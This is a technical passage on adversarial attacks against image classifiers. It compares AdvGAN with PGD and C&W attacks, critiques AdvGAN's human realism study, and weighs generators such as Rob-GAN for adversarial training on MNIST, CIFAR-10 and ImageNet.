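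On MNIST, fifty restarts of 100 steps require 5,000 gradient computations per image. At the C&W speed measured earlier, attacking 10,000 images this way would take about 13 minutes, though this network may be slower. Few generators could finish training in that time.

The choice of loss mattered much less than the number of starts. Cross-entropy beat the C&W loss in every pair, but on the secret network the margin was only 0.04 to 0.52 points, and with 50 restarts the gap between the two losses under PGD fell to 0.09 points. The C&W loss helps most on very confident networks, and the secret network doesn't seem to be one.

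Per-image attacks kept improving. In May 2018, an attack on the difference between two logits, with the best target class chosen for each image, lowered accuracy to 88.85%. PGD with more varied starting points lowered it to 88.13% in 2020, and the final leader lowered it to 88.00% in 2021. The gradient-free Square Attack reached 88.25%. No generator appears on the white-box board. A tester who had relied on AdvGAN's 88.93% would have overestimated the robust accuracy of this kind of network by about one point, compared with about four and a half points for one run of PGD.

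### How realistic the images look

Xiao and colleagues also argue that the discriminator makes AdvGAN's images look more natural. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 100 pairs of images, each containing an original photograph and an AdvGAN example that Inception v3 misclassified. Workers saw each pair for two seconds and then chose the more realistic image. The 50 workers made 500 choices and picked the AdvGAN image 49.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

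The result shows that people can hardly tell these particular images apart, which is unsurprising because no colour value had changed by more than 0.01, or about two and a half of 255 levels. The study did not include images from C&W, FGSM or a generator without a discriminator for comparison, and random noise of the same size might well have been just as hard to notice.

The MNIST examples would have been a harder test, because the perturbation limit of 0.3 allows visible grey marks. Xiao and colleagues note that the perturbations somewhat highlight the original digit.

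The study was also less precise than it appears. Xiao and colleagues give 49.4% ± 1.96%, but with 500 independent choices the 95% margin is about ±4.4 points. The true margin may be wider because each worker judged several pairs and each pair went to several workers.

### Generators in adversarial training

Xiao and colleagues hoped that a fast generator would speed up adversarial training, but they didn't try it. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) used a generator as the attacker during training. The resulting classifier was slightly more accurate on clean images than one trained on PGD examples, and the two were about equally robust to examples transferred from other networks. But the PGD-trained classifier was more robust to white-box attack with a limit of 0.3, so PGD training was the stronger defence.

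One likely reason is that a generator gives the classifier too little variety to learn from. Mądry and colleagues argue that FGSM training fails at large perturbation limits because FGSM produces a narrow set of examples that the network can memorise. A generator like AdvGAN produces only one perturbation per image at any point in its training, so a classifier may likewise learn to recognise patterns in its perturbations. The results of Hayes and Danezis's 20 rounds of retraining are consistent with this.

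*Rob-GAN* uses a generator to create new training images from random noise, while PGD still makes the perturbations. Liu and Hsieh reasoned that adversarial training makes a network robust around its training images but much less robust around new ones, and that more training images would narrow this gap. The table compares their classifier with ordinary adversarial training under PGD attacks. Their pixels run from −1 to 1, so the perturbation limits in the table are half those in the paper.

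| Dataset | Limit on the usual 0 to 1 scale | PGD training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 81.45% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 53.74% | 57.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 23.58% | 30.25% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0 | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.015 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the extra images improved robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On the ImageNet subset, clean accuracy rose more than accuracy under attack, so most of the improvement was not specific to robustness. Liu and Hsieh tested only with PGD, the attack used in training, and the gains might be smaller under an attack adapted to the defence.

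Liu and Hsieh report that Rob-GAN's image generator learns three to seven times as fast when its discriminator trains on PGD examples. Rob-GAN doesn't make adversarial training faster, because the classifier still needs a PGD search for every batch and the generator must be trained as well.

In adversarial training, a generator would save less computation than the comparison with C&W suggests. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps per batch, so a generator could replace at most seven gradient computations per batch. Updating the generator would require at least one gradient through the classifier, and running and training the generator and discriminator would take further computation.
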